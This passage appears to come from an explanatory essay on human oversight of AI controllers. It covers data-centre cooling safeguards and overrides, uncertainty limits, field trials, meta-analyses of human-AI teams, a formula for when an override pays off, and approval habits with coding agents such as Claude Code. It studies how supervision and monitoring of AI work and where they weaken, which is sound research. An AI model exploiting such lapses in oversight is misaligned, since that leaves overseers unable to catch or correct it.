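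The data centre operators learned some useful practices from the AI system's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling over more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators therefore asked whether the system could save as much energy without them, so they gave up routine control at their own request.

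In the next version, the AI collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks, models that learn patterns from data, predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The AI rules out combinations that would break a safety limit and sends the most efficient of the rest to the data centre. A local control system checks the instructions again before acting on them.

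Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The AI discards low-confidence actions, and the cloud and local systems each check the rest against their own limits. While the AI is in control, the system stays in constant contact with the equipment and monitors for violations. If the AI breaks a limit, the system switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators' commands take priority over the AI's, ordinary rule-based control is available as a backup, and the changeover is smooth to avoid sudden adjustments to the equipment.

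An operator who exits AI control hands the plant to the rule-based controller. This avoids much of the takeover problem Bainbridge described, because the operator doesn't have to run the cooling by hand. The home equivalent would be a button that returned a learning thermostat to a fixed schedule the family had already tested. In either case, someone still has to notice that something is wrong, and Gamble and Gao don't report how often operators left AI control or why.

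When the AI first took direct control, energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level. Nine months later, it was about 30% below. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to additional data. They achieved it even though they kept the AI within a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety.

### Writing down what the controller must not do

A later system for commercial buildings shows how such limits work. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller that considers about 100,000 combinations of settings for each decision. Several neural networks predict the result of each combination, and the spread of their predictions indicates how uncertain they are. The controller keeps a combination only if

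predicted value + α × standard deviation ≤ limit,

where a larger α makes it more cautious.

Suppose the chilled water must not go above 45°F and α is 1. A combination with a predicted temperature of 44.5°F and a standard deviation of 0.3°F passes, because the total is 44.8°F. Another has a lower predicted temperature, 44°F, but a standard deviation of 1.5°F, so its total is 45.5°F and the controller rejects it.

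This works only if someone has specified the right limits. The controller had 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the resulting conditions. Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was unacceptable but found it very difficult to list all such situations in advance. Some of their limits conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the old rule-based controller broke them too. People can often recognise a bad result that nobody thought to prohibit, which is a good reason to keep an override even when the list of limits is long.

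The past data were also misleading. The rule-based controller had kept many settings constant, so the early models learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from the other conditions. Their predictions still looked accurate, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the fault. The researchers found it by using the models to predict the effect of changing a temperature setting by half a degree, then comparing the results with what engineers expected.

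### How much the newer trials saved

Luo and colleagues tested their controller at a university and at a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 trial in a large Chinese data centre. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes the test closest to a home thermostat, in which a learned controller set the thermostat of an occupied house in Indiana for a month.

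| Trial | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 9% and 13% of the cooling plant's energy | A rule-based controller on alternate days |
| Meta | 20% of supply-fan energy and 4% of water | The building's usual control system |
| Zhan and colleagues | 14–21% of the cooling units' energy, relative to the servers' energy | Conventional controllers at other times |
| Mulayim and colleagues | 20.9% of heat-pump energy | The residents' own settings in an earlier winter |

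These percentages measure different things. Under conventional control, the cooling units in one of the Chinese server rooms used about 4.4% as much energy as the servers. In the best test of the learned controller, they used 3.4%. A saving of 21% therefore equalled only about 1% of the servers' energy. That test also compared a day in November with two days in May. However, a separate pair of two-week runs in summer favoured the learned controller at every level of server load.

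The comparison by Luo and colleagues is more convincing. They alternated the two controllers daily for three months, left out the two hours after each switch, and compared hours with similar weather and demand. Engineers had also improved the rule-based controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. Because this controller was also the fallback and ran every other day, staff would soon have noticed if it had stopped working.

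Other reports are harder to interpret. Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) reports a saving of 900 megawatt-hours a year at one data centre in Frankfurt. MIT reports summer savings of 10% to 70% in a single campus building. Uptime Institute warns that such figures are not always comparable and that operators may learn little from them about their own sites.

Meta and Zhan et al. both report that temperatures stayed within limits. Meta trained its controller in a simulator because experimenting on real equipment could overheat the servers. In China, the data centre's operator first let the learned controller run four of the 11 cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. Starting with four limited the harm an early mistake could do, because the other seven were still under conventional control.

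The controller did less well in the Indiana house, which became cold on the second day, leading a resident to complain. The controller then gave more weight to comfort, but over the month it still kept the house at an average of 18.3°C (65°F), compared with 19.9°C (68°F) under the residents' own settings. After the researchers adjusted for the lower indoor temperature, the saving fell from 20.9% to 8.0%, so much of the original saving came from keeping the house colder. A fixed rule prevented the controller from choosing a setpoint below 17°C. Two later complaints came when the house was at 18°C, even though this matched the preference the residents had stated at the time.

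Communication and measurement failures interrupted the trial five times, for about seven days in total. Such failures can also corrupt what a controller learns. If a command to raise the setpoint never reaches the thermostat, the controller may learn that raising the setpoint doesn't warm the house. An unrecorded override could cause the same kind of error. Mulayim and colleagues recommend that the controller read the setpoint back from the thermostat before learning from the result.

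The controller's model also came to imply that sunshine cooled the house. The controller still saved energy, so good results don't show that a learned model is sound. This fault might matter little in January but much more on a sunny day in April.

Data-centre operators remain cautious about letting AI control equipment. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), 31% said they would let a suitably trained AI adjust equipment settings within fixed limits, down from 35% a year earlier. While 71% would let it analyse sensor data or rank alarms, only 16% would let it change how the equipment is configured. Operators are more willing to automate information than action, the same boundary that appeared in the takeover experiments. The share who expected AI to lower the risk of human error fell by 11 percentage points, to 40%. The survey didn't specify a type of AI, so some respondents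 may have been thinking of chatbots rather than cooling controllers.

### Whether a person improves on the AI alone

The cooling trials measured controllers with human supervisors, so they can't show how much the supervisors contributed. Measuring that requires testing people alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023.

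They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

One set of experiments in the analysis illustrates both results. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%, so the help made people more accurate but still less accurate than the AI alone. In a bird-identification task with the same design, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 90%.

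The wider data show the same pattern. People and AI together did better than people alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an override is least useful where the AI outperforms its supervisor, which is also where people are most likely to want automation.

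AI systems have improved greatly since mid-2023, so AI probably now outperforms people in more of these tasks. The results varied widely, though, and most of the experiments asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. In tasks that involved creating something, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not statistically significant. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, and their average effect was also positive but not significant. That arrangement resembles a thermostat that controls the temperature while residents tell it about guests and holidays.

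Neither explanations from the AI nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference overall. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, argue that this is because most participants had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. They re-examined all 74 papers behind the analysis. Participants typically made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice, and were not told afterwards which answers had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

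| Conditions | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With explanations from the AI | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The table gives Hedges' g relative to the better of the person or the AI, with 95% credible intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true averages. Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse results. This makes sense if a plausible explanation makes people more willing to accept an answer they cannot check.

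The evidence for feedback is promising but weaker than the paper's title suggests. Both intervals for studies with feedback include zero, so combinations of person and AI may still have been no better than the AI or the person alone. None of the studies randomly assigned who received feedback, and those that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. Only three of the ten studies tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time.

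Feedback is also uneven outside the laboratory. Residents notice most false aways but few missed aways, so even after years of experience they can have learned almost nothing about missed aways.

### When an override helps

Most of these experiments measured average performance, while people often keep an override for rare errors that do serious harm. A simple formula can account for both. Suppose a share q of the AI's actions are good, each with a benefit b, and the rest are harmful, each with a cost h. A supervisor stops a share d of the harmful actions and wrongly stops a share a of the good ones. If stopping an action removes all of its effects, the supervisor adds on average

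(1 − q) × d × h − q × a × b

per action. The first term is the harm the supervisor prevents, and the second is the benefit lost to needless interventions.

The formula fits the two experiments if b and h are both 1, meaning that correcting an error helps as much as spoiling a correct answer hurts. In the hotel-review task, q was 0.73 and people lowered accuracy by four percentage points. If they corrected 40% of the AI's errors, which would have added about 11 points, they must also have spoiled about 20% of its correct answers. In the bird task, people raised accuracy by 17 points, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they spoiled any correct answers.

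When errors are rare but very harmful, the value of an override depends on how many of them the supervisor catches. Suppose 99% of actions are good and worth 1 unit each, a harmful action does 50 units of harm, and the supervisor wrongly stops 5% of the good ones. In 1,000 actions, a supervisor who catches 80% of the harmful ones stops eight of the ten and prevents 400 units of harm. Wrongly stopping good actions loses about 50 units, so the net gain is about 350, or 0.35 per action. A supervisor who catches only 5% of the harmful actions prevents 25 units of harm on average but still loses about 50, a net loss of about 0.02 per action.

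The supervisor breaks even when

d = (q × a × b) / ((1 − q) × h).

In this example, that is just under 10%. The next table shows what happens if the AI becomes ten times as reliable, with b still at 1.

| Good actions | Cost of a harmful action | Good actions wrongly stopped | Catch rate needed to break even | Gain per action if the supervisor catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50 | 5% | 9.9% | +0.35 |
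| 99.9% | 50 | 5% | 99.9% | −0.01 |
| 99.9% | 50 | 0.5% | 10.0% | +0.035 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 5% | 10.0% | +0.35 |

As an AI becomes more reliable, a supervisor who intervenes as often as before can start to do more harm than good, even if they are no worse at the job. The override remains worthwhile if people interrupt good actions less often or if the remaining errors are more serious. This is a reason to keep an off switch for an AI that rarely fails, but not necessarily to have someone approve each action.

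A system could flag only its riskiest actions for a person to check. In the original example, suppose it flags 50 of the 1,000 actions, including eight of the ten harmful ones. A supervisor with the same skill would then catch about 6.4 harmful actions and wrongly stop about two good ones, for a net gain of about 318 units. That is 91% of the gain from checking everything, with 5% of the checks. But this depends on how well the system can recognise its own risky actions, and nobody would check the two harmful actions it missed.

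The formula leaves out the supervisor's time and assumes that overrides work. If half of all attempts failed, the gain of 0.35 would fall to about 0.18. The formula also assumes that stopping a good action loses its whole benefit. If the action can go ahead a few minutes later, a needless intervention loses much less. Turning up the heat by mistake is easy to reverse, but braking wrongly on a motorway may cause a crash.

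Cars show how much the catch rate can matter. In a driver-supervised car, such as a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. A driverless taxi, such as Waymo's, has nobody at the wheel and must stop safely by itself if it can't continue. Suppose a supervised car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them. It will crash about once every million miles, as often as a driverless car that makes one such mistake every million miles. If the driver gets used to the car and catches only 95%, the supervised car will crash five times as often, while the driverless car's crash rate stays the same. Such a decline is plausible, since half the participants in a driving simulation by de Waard and colleagues failed to take over. Real crash rates are hard to compare because the two kinds of car often drive on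 different roads, and a supervised car's rate also reflects the mistakes its driver prevented.

### Approving what coding agents do

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software for a user. By default, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asks for permission before it acts. This puts it at level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, where the computer acts if a person approves. Users can turn on full automatic approval, and the agent then keeps working unless they interrupt it.

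Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined how people use these options. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 or more used it over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% among people who had used it about ten times. Experienced users tend to stop reviewing each action and instead intervene "only when needed," according to a summary in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*.

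This looks like a change in how people supervise, not just a loss of attention. Users who turn on automatic approval have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad step they could previously have rejected, so interruptions should rise even if users are no more vigilant. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, where it goes wrong more often. People who reach 750 sessions may have been unusually willing to trust the agent from the start. The figures don't measure what share of harmful actions either group caught.

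When Claude Code does ask for permission, people nearly always give it. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports an approval rate of 93%. That sounds like inattention, but a careful reviewer would also approve most requests if most of them were good. In the earlier example, where 99% of actions are good and the supervisor wrongly stops 5% of those, the expected approval rate is

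q × (1 − a) + (1 − q) × (1 − d).

The supervisor who catches 80% of harmful actions approves about 94% of requests, and the one who catches 5% approves about 95%. These rates are almost identical, even though the first supervisor is valuable and the second is worse than having none. A better test would be to insert some requests known to be harmful and count how many of them people refuse, much as researchers planted failures in the complacency experiments.

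The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. In 45 minutes, an agent can take many actions that depend on an early mistake. Interrupting it may stop further actions without undoing the damage, so users of automatic approval need a way to restore earlier versions of their files as well as a stop button. Agents have become more capable since January, so these figures may already understate how long people let them run.

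### Doctors working without AI after getting used to it

A learned system can also affect how well people perform when it isn't available. In a 2025 study of 1,443 patients, Marcin Romańczyk and his colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found potential polyps in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% when they worked without it afterwards. Both rates are for unaided procedures, although *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse* (Rogelberg, 2025) presents the higher one as the rate with AI.

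The six-percentage-point difference is a relative drop of about 21%. If each period included about half the patients, chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about 1 in 100 comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This rough calculation ignores any similarity between patients who saw the same doctor.

Something other than AI could still have caused the drop. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use the aid, so the two periods may have differed in patients, workload or staff. Once a clinic has AI, doctors might also use it for patients they expect to have polyps, which would lower the rate among patients examined without it. A stronger study would introduce the aid at randomly chosen clinics and compare unaided procedures there with those at clinics that don't have it yet.

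Romańczyk hadn't expected the result and collected no data on its cause. The aid draws a green box around a suspicious area, and he suspects that doctors got used to waiting for the box and searched less thoroughly themselves. If the problem is attention rather than lost skill, a reminder or a short period of unaided work might be enough to restore the habit of searching thoroughly.

Even if AI did cause the whole drop, clinics might be right to use it. If the AI is unavailable for 10% of procedures, a six-point loss in those procedures lowers the overall detection rate by 0.6 points, and a gain of 0.7 points in the other 90% would make up for it. If the AI is unavailable for half of procedures, the gain in the other half has to be six points. A loss of unaided ability matters more when people often have to work without an AI system.

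### Supervisors who never trained for the job

Doctors and data-centre operators learned their work before they had AI to help them, but many users of generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, have no training in the tasks they give it. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, point out that such systems automate all four stages of a task at once, from gathering information to specifying an action, in almost any subject. The classic findings about automation, including the lumberjack effect, came from trained operators doing narrow tasks. Pak and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether those effects will stay the same, grow stronger or change in some other way with generative AI.

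Most experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used students, whose training might have been only an hour or two of practice. But the students knew what the task was, what counted as a failure and what to do about one. Someone who asks an AI for legal advice or a computer program may know none of these things.

An untrained person has little skill to lose, so they may not experience the kind of decline that the colonoscopy study suggests. But they may also be unable to recognise a bad answer, and paying closer attention would help them much less than it helped people watching an engine gauge. There is some evidence of this problem in the hotel-review experiment, where participants were worse than the AI at the task and their corrections lowered its accuracy.

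But people also have useful knowledge that doesn't come from training. Someone who knows nothing about travel booking may still see at once that an AI's itinerary for a family holiday ignores a child's allergy, just as an untrained resident knows when the house is cold.
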